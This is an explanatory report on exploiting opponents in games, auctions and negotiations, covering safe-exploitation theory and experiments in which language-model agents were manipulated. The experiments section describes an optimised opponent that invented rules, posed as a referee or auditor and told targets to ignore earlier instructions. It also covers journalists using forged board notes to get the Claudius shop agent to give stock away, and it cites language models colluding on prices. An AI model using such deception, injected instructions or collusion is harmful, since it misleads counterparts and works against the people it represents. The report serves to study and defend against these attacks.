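The agent can't profit without taking some risk of this kind. Playing all three moves equally often is the only strategy that nobody can beat on average, but it earns zero against everyone. To earn more, the agent has to favour some moves, and every such strategy loses to some reply. Likewise, in other two-player zero-sum games, every non-equilibrium strategy has an exploitability above zero.

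### Hedging against a wrong model

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), propose a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that the counterpart follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. It then chooses the strategy $\sigma$ that maximises

$$p\,u(\sigma, \hat{\sigma}) + (1-p)\,\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma, \sigma')$$

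where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the model of the counterpart and $u$ is the agent's average payoff. At $p = 1$ this gives the best response, and at $p = 0$ an equilibrium strategy. In the rock-paper-scissors example, there are only three answers:

| $p$ | Strategy | Average if the model is right | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | All three moves equally | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | +0.17 | −0.33 |
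| Above 8/9 | Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

Mixing paper with rock keeps two thirds of the profit and cuts the maximum loss to 0.33 a round, because rock beats the scissors that a counterpart would use against paper. A simpler hedge is to play the best response in a random third of the rounds and each of the three moves with equal probability in the rest. This has the same maximum loss but earns only 0.08 a round.

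Johanson and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response. Because $p$ does not directly limit losses, the agent has to compute the exploitability for several values of $p$ and pick a value whose exploitability it can accept. It also has to solve the whole modified game. Johanson and colleagues could do this only for a simplified version of poker, and a strategy's exploitability may be different in the full game.

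They tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em. To model a program, they typically recorded its choices over five million hands. One target, A60, was a failed experiment that lost heavily to anyone who understood it. The table shows winnings per hand in thousandths of a small bet, the fixed stake in the early rounds of betting. A player that folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs | Worst result |
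|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to A60 | +2,170 | −472 | −701 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +7 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +93 | +51 | 0 |

The best response lost to all seven other programs. Even a small error in the model can reduce profits. Two of the programs differed only in how long their designers had run the same algorithm, yet a best response to one won 75 against the other, compared with 106 for the best response designed for that opponent. With restricted responses, the figures were 105 and 111. An agent that practises against a slightly outdated copy of its counterpart therefore has good reason to hedge.

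In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe an agent that computes a strategy's exact worst case before using it. The agent plays the strategy only if its worst-case expected loss per hand is within a set budget. A wrong model of the opponent can then reduce the agent's profit, but it can't push the expected loss over the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, this method earned 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for proof that an exploit is profitable. Randomly mixing the best response with equilibrium play, using the same model, produced a worst-case expected loss 13.6 times the budget. The exact check works only in games small enough for a computer to search completely.

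### Staking only what the counterpart has given away

A budget per hand still allows losses to add up over many hands. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter standard by requiring that the agent's expected total never fall below what equilibrium play guarantees. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent under this condition.

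Their solution relies on "gifts", which are mistakes that cost the counterpart something even against an equilibrium strategy. The agent starts with equilibrium play and keeps an account $k$, which begins at zero. After each round it updates the account:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the agent's strategy in that round, $a_t$ is the counterpart's move, and $v$ is the value of the game. In one version of the method, the agent switches to a best response only when the account is at least as large as that response's exploitability.

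In rock-paper-scissors, the account stays at zero. Every move breaks even on average against the equal mix, so a counterpart that plays too much rock makes no gifts, and the agent never exploits it. In a version with a fourth move, "leaf", that loses to the other three, the equal mix of rock, paper and scissors wins a point whenever the counterpart plays leaf. After one leaf, the account holds one point. The agent can then play paper to exploit the excess rock, because a round of paper can lose at most one point. If the counterpart plays scissors in that round, the account returns to zero and the agent goes back to the equal mix.

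Lucky wins don't count as gifts, because the formula uses the average payoff of the agent's strategy instead of the actual result. Over many rounds of equal mixing, lucky wins and unlucky losses cancel out. An agent that staked its lucky wins could lose them to a well-prepared counterpart and would then have nothing to offset its unlucky losses.

The guarantee requires a two-player zero-sum game and an exact equilibrium strategy. It covers the expected total, so the agent can still lose a particular match. In games with hidden cards, the agent must also assume that the counterpart would have played perfectly wherever the agent couldn't observe a mistake. Jeary and Turrini remove the need for an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for large poker games, but their agent is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst-case result of the strategy it starts with.

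*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines a learning algorithm with equilibrium play and proves that an agent can exploit weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games with essentially no expected risk. But gathering evidence about an opponent can be risky. In poker, players see an opponent's cards only if neither folds, so an agent may have to stay in a bad hand to see them. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures how much of this hidden behaviour an agent can observe without letting its worst-case result fall below a set minimum.

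### Steering a counterpart that learns

An agent can also profit from a counterpart that learns by a known rule, because the agent's own moves determine what the counterpart learns. Many learning algorithms, including Exp3, the pricing algorithm mentioned earlier, have a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that over a long game they earn almost as much per round as the best single option would have. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that a seller can still take almost all the surplus of a buyer that uses such an algorithm, if the algorithm is also "mean-based". A mean-based algorithm nearly always picks the option that would have earned the most in total so far.

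An example from their paper, with the numbers scaled up, shows how this starts. A roaster offers a café one bag of rare beans a day for 300 days. Depending on bookings, the bag is worth €10 to the café on half the days, €20 on a quarter and €40 on the other quarter. The best fixed price earns the roaster €3,000.

Instead, the roaster gives the beans away for 150 days and then charges €40. The café's algorithm keeps a separate record for each kind of day. On €20 days, each purchase gains the café €20 in the first half and loses it €20 in the second. The total for those days stays positive until the end, so the café keeps buying. On €10 days, each purchase in the second half loses €30, and the café stops buying on those days after 50 days of high prices. The roaster earns €4,000.

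The roaster staggers several offers to take nearly everything. Offer 1 is free for 20 days and costs €40 from then on. Offer 2 provides nothing until day 21, is free for the next 20 days, and then costs €40. Offer 3 becomes free on day 41, and so on.

Consider a café that values every bag at €10. By day 20, offer 1 has a record of +€200. From day 21 its record falls by €30 a day, while that of offer 2 rises by €10 a day. After five days both stand at €50, and the café switches to offer 2, which is free for another 15 days. In those 20 days the café has paid €40 five times, or €200, for beans worth €200 to it. Then offer 2 starts to charge, and the cycle repeats. The same schedule works on cafés with other values:

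| Value of a bag to the café | Days at €40 in each 20-day cycle | Total paid | Total value of the beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 5 | €200 | €200 |
| €20 | 10 | €400 | €400 |
| €40 | 20 | €800 | €800 |

The roaster doesn't need to know what the beans are worth to the café. Over 300 days it collects 93% of their total value, missing only the value of the first 20 bags. Braverman and colleagues prove that over enough rounds a seller can get as close to 100% as it likes. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several competing buyers.

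The full result requires a buyer that considers bidding above its own value, because the auction version labels every offer as a €40 bid. A café that never overbids keeps part of its surplus, but the roaster can still beat a fixed price by lowering its minimum bid over time. With a minimum of €20 for 100 days and €10 afterwards, the roaster earns €3,500. On €40 days, the café keeps bidding €20 even after the minimum drops to €10, because the €20 bid has the better record.

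Paying €40 for beans worth €20 isn't necessarily foolish, because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, a learner can't know whether a bad spell is permanent. They also cite a study in which most advertisers on the search engine Bing bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning, though this doesn't establish that the advertisers used mean-based algorithms.

### Which learners resist

A café can protect itself by also comparing its results with what it would have earned by acting as it does on lower-value days. It would notice that on €20 days it would have earned more by stopping buying on day 200, as it did on €10 days. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller facing this kind of buyer can earn essentially no more than by charging the best fixed price.

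*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines the same question for two-player games in general. It compares the manipulating agent's profit with its Stackelberg value, the amount it would earn by committing to a policy and letting the learner best-respond. Under mild assumptions, the agent can get almost this much per round against any no-regret learner. In the long run, it can't get more if the game is zero-sum, if the learner has only two moves, or if the learner has no swap regret.

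Ordinary regret compares a learner's result with playing one move throughout. Swap regret also considers whether the learner would have done better by replacing every use of one move with another. The difference matters in a small game from Deng and colleagues, where each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the learner's (the 0.01 stands for any small gain):

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
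| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent's Stackelberg value is zero, but over 1,000 rounds it can earn more by playing Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. A mean-based learner settles on Left in the first half. In the second half, Left's total soon turns negative, while Middle is still far behind because it would have lost 500 points in the first half. The learner therefore plays Right nearly to the end, and the agent earns 2 points a round during that time, which averages about 1 a round over the whole game.

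The learner has almost no ordinary regret, since no single move would have earned it more than about zero. But it would have gained nearly 500 points by replacing every Right with Middle. An algorithm without swap regret would learn to make that switch, and the agent would then lose 2 points a round by playing Bottom.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm without this protection, there is some game in which an opponent can earn substantially more than its Stackelberg value. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the protection can take a very long time to take effect, and that games with private information or several moves in sequence require stronger conditions. Bargaining usually has both, so a negotiating agent can't rely on low swap regret alone.

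A learner that resists manipulation may still get a poor deal. In the earlier game where a roaster committed to charging full price on 80% of orders, a truthful café kept only €2 of €10. A café without swap regret would end up in the same position. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the best long-run reply to such a learner is to play the Stackelberg policy in every round. An agent facing several learners can earn less than its Stackelberg value, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two.

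### When both sides can lose

Restricted Nash responses and safe exploitation depend on two facts about zero-sum games that don't hold in bargaining. In a zero-sum game, a counterpart that lowers its own payoff raises the agent's, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees the agent at least the value of the game, whichever equilibrium strategy the counterpart plays.

Suppose the café and the espresso dealer each name a price and trade only if the two prices match. Any price between their limits of €600 and €900 is an equilibrium, because if one side insists on it, the other does best to agree. But if the café insists on €700 and the dealer on €800, each is playing an equilibrium strategy and both get nothing. The café can guarantee itself only the zero surplus from walking away, so a method that protects only that guarantee gives it no useful protection.

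*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) adapts the restricted Nash response to games of this kind. The agent assumes that the counterpart follows the model with some probability and otherwise acts in its own interest. This suits bargaining better than assuming that the counterpart wants to harm the agent, since a dealer wants to sell machines and gains nothing from hurting the café.

In bargaining, a wrong model of the counterpart can be expensive even if the counterpart never tries to exploit the error. Say the dealer's limit is either €600 or €700, and the café can make one final offer. An offer of €720 succeeds in both cases and earns the café €180. An offer of €620 earns €280 if the limit is €600, but if the limit is €700, there is no sale and the café misses out on the €180. The lower offer is better only if the café is more than 64% sure that the limit is €600.

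Even a correct model doesn't guarantee that the lower offer will succeed. If a dealer with a limit of €600 refuses €620, it gives up only €20, while the café loses €280. The harder an agent presses, the less its counterpart loses by punishing it with a refusal, and a dealer that expects to sell the café more machines may decide that doing so is worth €20.

One side can also increase its profit without taking it from the other. When the roaster gave its beans away for 150 days and then charged €40, it earned €1,000 more than with a fixed price of €20, and the café's surplus was €1,500 in both cases. The extra money came from days when the café would not have bought at €20. With the staggered offers, the café kept almost none of the surplus.

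An agent with an accurate model can also find a trade that benefits both sides, such as Friday delivery, which was worth €80 to the café and cost the dealer €20. If the two are about to settle on €700 without delivery, the café's agent could offer €730 with delivery, which would raise the café's gain from €200 to €250 and the dealer's from €100 to €110. It could instead use the same knowledge to offer €630 with delivery, which would give the café €350 and the dealer €10. If the dealer is sure to accept €730 and a refusal ends the talks, the €630 offer earns the café more on average only if the dealer accepts it more than 71% of the time.

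## What happened when AI agents and trading bots were exploited?

An agent that knows its counterpart well can press for a better price, but the counterpart should still refuse any deal that leaves it worse off than walking away. Language model agents have often accepted such deals, both in experiments and in a real office shop.

### An opponent that learns only from profit

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test. The target's opponent was GPT-5.2, and their search changed only its prompt. In each of five rounds, the search generated three variants of every surviving prompt, tried them in games against the target and kept the four that earned the most.

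The targets were six models told to maximise their own payoff. Each played four two-player games, with up to ten turns for messages and moves. One was the division of 100 units described at the start, in which each side has a private cost of 30. In the auction, both bidders value an item at 30 and make one sealed bid each, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. In the trade game, a seller with a cost of 40 rents out computing time to a buyer that values it at 80. The last game is a shared project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. Both players secretly pledge a contribution, and if the pledges total less than 100, the project fails and nobody pays.

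The table shows the opponent's average surplus before and after the search.

| Target | Division of 100 | Auction | Trade | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.5 | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.9 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.3 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
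| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 → 42.4 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 → 39.1 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

Every agreement in the division game leaves 40 to share after costs, so whenever the opponent gets more than 40, the target would have done better to refuse. The results for GPT-OSS-120B are consistent with the opponent taking 95 units and leaving the target 5 in every game.

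A trade also creates 40 to share, as does a project for which the players pledge exactly 100. As the seller, GPT-OSS-120B agreed to an average price of 20 or less for something that cost it 40. In the shared project, it paid the full 100 for something worth 70 to it, while the opponent paid nothing. The auction has no such threshold because the losing bidder gets zero, but a surplus of 29 means the opponent won an item worth 30 by bidding about 1.

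In the division game, GPT-5.2 seems to have refused more often than the other models, but when it did agree, it accepted worse terms than MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.6 or Kimi-K2. Wang and colleagues report that its opponent averaged 39.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged −13.1. If both averages come from the same 20 games, the two sides together earned 26 per game instead of 40, so only 13 games ended in a deal. In those 13, the opponent averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 lost about 20. The opponent's overall average, just below 40, makes GPT-5.2's bargaining look much better than it was because it includes the seven games without a deal.

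The opponent also ran on GPT-5.2, so its gain came from its prompt, not from a more capable model.

Each average comes from only 20 games. The confidence intervals beside the increases in the main results also appear to be for a different quantity. For GPT-OSS-120B, the increase is 44.5 but the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0, which fits the opponent's average after the search. Most of the increases are too large for this to matter. The result for GPT-5.2 is the least precise, with an interval from 25 to 53 for the opponent's average.

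### Invented rules and false authority

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponent's messages by similarity and had a language model label the groups. Many of the messages created false urgency, for example by mentioning a cheaper supplier whose offer was about to expire. In others, the opponent invented rules. Depending on the game, it claimed that the display had swapped the two players' shares, that only very low bids were valid, or that the system might not record the second pledge. It also posed as a referee, an auditor or a compliance office, and threatened penalties for further haggling.

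In the shared project, the opponent sometimes claimed that it could contribute at most 20 and presented this as a generous matching grant. In one game, it later raised this supposedly fixed limit to 40. Other groups contained ordinary bargaining, such as proposals to split evenly or trade small concessions.

In the trade game, the opponent probed by making a low offer, promising to close at once, asking for the seller's lowest price and then raising its offer a little. Most of the other tactics require no knowledge of the target's costs. A seller that believes an official rule caps prices at 30 will sell at 30 whether its cost is 10 or 40. The search mainly revealed information about the target's policy, in particular which false claims it would act on.

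Wang and colleagues say the opponent did not rely mainly on prompt injection. But in each of the four games, at least one group of messages has a label mentioning injected or hijacked instructions, and several of the "authority" messages also tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions. The labels don't show how much profit each tactic earned, so it is unclear how much of the damage an injection filter would have prevented. Such a filter would probably let through a lie about an expiring offer, because it looks like normal business.

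The targets could have caught the invented rules because their instructions contained the real ones. They also knew their costs, so they could have seen with one subtraction that 5 units don't cover a cost of 30.

### Learning from the worst games

The transcripts of these failures turned out to be useful for defence. For three of the games, Wang and colleagues selected those in which the target had ended up with a loss. For the auction, where a bad result doesn't show up as a loss, they selected games in which the opponent had earned at least 25. They gave the transcripts to the target model, which summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the list to the start of its prompt. Then it faced the same opponent again. These are the target's averages in the division game:

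| Target | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | +5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | +1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | +9.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | +5.7 |

The targets' averages also became positive in the trade game and the shared project. In the auction, the opponent no longer earned 25 or more in any game.

The rules stopped the losses but did not produce good deals. An even split of the surplus in the division game would give the target 20, but the best result with the rules was 9.3. The averages don't show whether the targets refused most offers or accepted small profits. The difference matters to a principal because an agent that refuses everything suspicious may also refuse honest customers.

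The test was also easy, because the target had written its rules after reading the tactics of the opponent it then faced. A real opponent would notice that its old messages had stopped working and look for new ones. In preliminary results from Wang and colleagues, targets with rules still did well against a newly optimised opponent in most settings, although a minority needed further rounds of attack and defence.

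The targets also started every game afresh, so a target that had just lost 25 could not be more careful the next time. A human seller who had made the same mistake twice would probably stop dealing with that buyer. All the attacks came from one model, and Wang and colleagues excluded games in which an agent's output was not a valid move.

### A shop that gave away its stock

People have exploited an AI agent to get real goods without using any automated search. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Claudius, a modified version of Claude, ran in the company's San Francisco office. Employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

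Anthropic then moved the experiment to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists could talk to Claudius in a Slack channel. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how the journalists twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by convincing it to embrace its "communist roots" and later by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of its supervisor, another AI agent. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away. By the end, the shop had lost more than $1,000.

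The forged notes used false authority, much like the messages that Wang and colleagues' search had found. Probing was easy for the journalists because they faced no penalty for failed attempts, Claudius kept talking to them, and anyone in the channel could build on what a colleague had tried. They were also trying to break the shop, so its losses are weak evidence of how it would have done with ordinary customers.

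The appeal to communist roots is a different kind of tactic that a tester might never think to include. Microsoft researchers found a similar weakness in negotiating agents, which resisted ordinary pressure but fell for odd strategies. An agent that passes a test of familiar sales tricks may therefore still be easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues' search partly avoids this problem because it keeps any message that makes money, however strange, but it is limited to messages that its own model generates.

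Sellers can also exploit an agent without persuading it. In Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market with agents on both sides, leading models served people well under ideal conditions but did worse as the market grew. Their failures included vulnerability to manipulation and "speed bias", a preference for offers that arrive early. A seller that knows about the bias can exploit it by replying faster than its competitors, without learning what a buyer wants or can afford.

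### Better and worse agents in one market

Project Deal, the office market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, shows what happens when some people have a better agent than others, although nobody set out to exploit anyone. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent then had $100 to spend and traded without consulting its owner again.

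Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. The 186 deals come from one of the all-Opus runs, the only run of the four whose deals the participants carried out. They were worth just over $4,000 in total.

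Participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike, with the same owner and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

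The people with the weaker agent did not notice. They could see the price their agent got but not the price a better agent would have got. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

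These price gaps show unequal skill, but not that Opus was better at reading its counterparts. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. A higher opening price could explain much of that difference even if neither agent had inferred anything about the buyers. To separate the causes, researchers would need an experiment like the one in TERMS-Bench that gave each model its counterpart's private facts.

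Agents with useful information about a counterpart did not always exploit it. The agent that bought the bike for $65 had said in its public advertisement that it could spend up to $100. The selling agent, also running on Opus, suggested only about $75, then proposed to split the difference when the buyer offered $55. A profit-seeking company's agent might have asked for $100.

Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively gained no clear advantage. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their higher asking prices accounted for nearly all of the difference. Buyers with aggressive agents didn't pay less either.

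Project Swap, the book exchange of September 2026, was a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. It ran across six offices, and Anthropic reran every market dozens of times. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. The agents traded well, and the results fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. The same problem had appeared in Project Deal, when one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

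So neither project measures how much an agent gains from probing its counterpart. The participants were also colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and Anthropic did not try to make either market adversarial.

### Buyers that reveal their budgets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a more direct example of a seller learning something and using it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, they had nine older models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below wholesale cost to 20% above retail price.

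Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these negotiations and found that the seller had often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer revealed its budget, although its instructions said not to do so unless necessary. The seller then based its offers on that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting.

Suppose a buyer has $1,200 for a laptop that retails at $1,000. The seller can simply ask for the buyer's budget, and an honest answer could raise the price by as much as $200. The buyer can avoid this loss without inferring anything, because it already knows the retail price. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not overpay in this way, but the other four models all did at least occasionally.

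A small budget could help a buyer. When the buyer could not afford even the wholesale cost, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, agreed to sell below cost almost 18.5% of the time. Even o4-mini, which never sold at a loss when buyers had larger budgets, sometimes did so. These buyers' budgets were in fact small, but a seller that gives in to them may also give in to a buyer that only claims to be poor.

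Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest averages. They suggest that a buyer with a large budget stops bargaining as soon as the price is within it. But part of the gap results from the experiment's design, because a buyer whose budget equals the wholesale cost can't accept a small discount without exceeding its budget.

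To estimate the cost of having a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1 against GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. They compared the results with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself, using only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The weaker models received about 9.5% less on average as sellers and paid up to about 2% more as buyers.

A weak seller loses a larger share of its profit than 9.5%, because that figure is a share of the price. If a shop buys a machine for €800 and would normally sell it for €1,000, a price 9.5% lower reduces its profit from €200 to €105. However, the average payment in these cases was over $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably account for most of the result.

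As in Project Deal, the comparison doesn't show why the weaker agents lost. They may have misread the other side, but they also made mistakes unrelated to inference. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its own budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 models in TERMS-Bench almost never accepted a price when no deal made sense. But the buyers in that test faced a simple program whose messages could not contain false statements about the rules.

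### Bait for trading bots

A criminal case in New York, *United States v. Peraire-Bueno*, concerns a much larger sum and bots that followed fixed trading rules. Federal prosecutors charged brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. The indictment, announced in May 2024, alleges that in April 2023 the brothers took about $25 million in digital currency from the owners of several trading bots, through trades that took about 12 seconds.

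The bots operated on Ethereum, a public ledger that adds a new block of transactions roughly every 12 seconds. Traders can see many orders before they go through. Some bots look for a pending purchase large enough to push up the price of a coin. They buy the coin first, wait for that purchase to raise the price, and sell immediately afterwards. If a pending order will push a coin from $1.00 to $1.10, a bot that buys first earns almost 10 cents a coin, at the expense of the trader who placed the order.

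This works only if the three transactions happen in the right order, so the bot submits them as a package. The validator, the computer that publishes the next block, could steal the profit by rearranging the package. To prevent this, an intermediary called a relay hides the block's contents until the validator signs a commitment to publish it unchanged.

According to the indictment, the brothers began with a series of bait transactions to learn what kind of order would attract the bots. These were probes of the bots' policy. The brothers also set up their own validators and waited until Ethereum selected one of them to publish a block. They then sent eight purchase orders based on what they had learned. In response, the bots committed about $25 million to buy thinly traded coins to resell a moment later.

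The brothers' validator then allegedly sent the relay a false signature. A flaw in the relay's software caused it to reveal the block's contents anyway. The brothers replaced their eight purchases with sales of the same coins, which they already held. The bots' purchases went through, the brothers collected the money, and the bots were left with almost worthless coins.

The brothers needed to know the bots' policy, but their plan also depended on the flaw in the relay. Without that flaw, the bots would have bought ahead of the eight orders, sold at the higher price and profited at the brothers' expense. The bots' owners had relied on the package staying in order, and their bots had no way to respond when it didn't.

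Prosecutors described the scheme as a high-speed bait and switch. The defence argued that the brothers had made no false promises and had beaten predatory bots with a trading strategy that the system's rules allowed. In November 2025, the jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial. Prosecutors then asked for a second trial.

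## Can market rules make probing unnecessary?

An agent probes because its counterpart has a reason to hide its type. A market designer can try to remove that reason by choosing rules that make it in the counterpart's interest to tell the truth. This works well in some auctions, but when only two parties bargain, it usually means losing part of the surplus.

### The revelation principle

Suppose the café and the espresso dealer have each settled on a policy for haggling, and neither could gain by changing its own. A mediator then offers to haggle for them. Each side privately tells the mediator its limit. The mediator works out the deal the two policies would have produced with those limits and imposes it.

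The café now has no reason to lie. If it could get a better deal by giving its limit as €800 instead of €900, it could have got the same deal when it haggled, by acting like a café with a limit of €800. Its original policy would then not have been its best, contradicting the starting assumption. This is the revelation principle, which Myerson and Satterthwaite explain in much the same way in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, an incentive-compatible mechanism exists that has the same outcomes and only requires the parties to report their types.

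The principle doesn't improve anyone's deal, since the mediator reproduces the old outcomes, including the failed talks. It is mainly a tool for proofs. To show that no market rules can achieve some result, a theorist only needs to check the rules under which everyone reports truthfully.

### An auction that needs no opponent model

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the café values a grinder at €100. The table shows what the café gains from three possible bids, depending on the highest rival bid.

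| Highest rival bid | Café bids €80 | Café bids €100 | Café bids €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €70 | €30 | €30 | €30 |
| €90 | €0 | €10 | €10 |
| €110 | €0 | €0 | −€10 |

Bidding €100 is at least as good as the other bids in every row. The café's bid affects only whether it wins, because the price is set by its rivals' bids. Winning is profitable exactly when the highest rival bid is below €100, and a bid of €100 wins in exactly those cases. This holds whether the rivals are honest, bluffing or choosing at random, so the café's agent doesn't need an opponent model. Economists call such an auction strategy-proof.

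In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the café would want to bid €71 against a rival bid of €70 and €91 against one of €90. Knowing the rival's policy is then worth up to €20.

### Reserve prices and bidding rings

Sellers usually set a reserve price, below which they won't sell. If a seller learns its reserve from past bids, the ratchet effect returns, even in an auction that is truthful when held once. A café that is the only serious bidder for a weekly case of coffee pays just the reserve when it wins. It does better to bid low, because bidding its full value gains it nothing this week and raises next week's reserve.

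*Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018) describes a subtler response, in which a bidder bids above its value for an item when that value is low. The bidder in effect pays the seller for a lower reserve price. If all bidders do this, they can recover everything they lost to reserve prices.

A seller doesn't always need to learn from bids. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, show that a constant reserve price is best when the seller already knows how bidders' values are distributed and the distribution meets a standard regularity condition. If the seller doesn't know the distribution, learning from bids can raise revenue considerably, and they present a mechanism that does this while keeping truthful bidding approximately optimal. A seller can reduce the incentive to underbid by setting each bidder's reserve only from the other bidders' past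 bids, so that a truthful bid doesn't raise the price its own bidder faces. This method requires more than one bidder.

Collusion is another problem. Suppose three bidders value the grinder at €100, €90 and €50. With truthful bids, the winner pays €90. If the second bidder agrees to stay away, the price falls to €50, and the two can share the €40 they save. The auction's rules also discourage the second bidder from breaking the agreement, because the chosen winner still bids €100 and the second bidder would have to pay that much for something worth €90 to it. In a first-price auction, the chosen winner would bid just over €50, and the second bidder could profit by bidding €60. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) cites pricing experiments in which language models colluded, so a designer can't assume that software agents will compete.

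### An auctioneer who can cheat

The café also has to trust whoever runs the auction. If it bids €100 and the second-highest bid is €70, the auctioneer can claim that someone bid €99 and charge the café €99. The café can't detect the lie, because a rival might really have bid €99.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer can't gain from any deviation that has an "innocent explanation" for every bidder, meaning that what each bidder sees could also have happened if the auctioneer had followed the rules. The problem arises in practice. The paper quotes an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. It also quotes an industry newsletter reporting that some online advertising exchanges raised the minimum price after the bids had arrived.

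Akbarpour and Li compare auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue, assuming that bidders' values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution and only the winner pays. An auction of this kind can be static (everyone bids once, without seeing other bids), strategy-proof or credible, but it can't be all three:

| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
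| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending, where the price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

The ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €100, and the café's last rival drops out at €70. The auctioneer could invent another rival to push the price to €80. But the café's value could be anywhere from €70 to €100, so it would stay in only two times out of three. The fake rival would bring in €53 on average, less than the €70 from an honest sale.

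An agent that bids its true value in a sealed-bid second-price auction has no reason to probe its rivals. But it reveals to the auctioneer the most it would pay, which is the number a prober would want, and the auctioneer may profit from knowing it.

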